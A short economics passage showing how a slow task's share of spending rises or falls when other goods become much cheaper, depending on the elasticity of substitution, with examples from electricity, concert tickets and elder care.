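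A task that looks minor today can also become the main limit. Suppose a slow task receives 5% of spending, and everything else becomes 100 times cheaper relative to it. If the effective elasticity is 0.5, the task's share of spending rises to about 34%. If it is 1.5, the share falls to about 0.5%. Electricity may be closer to the first case because nearly everything needs it, while concert tickets may be closer to the second. Care for the elderly could be closer to either, depending on how much of it people come to accept from machines.
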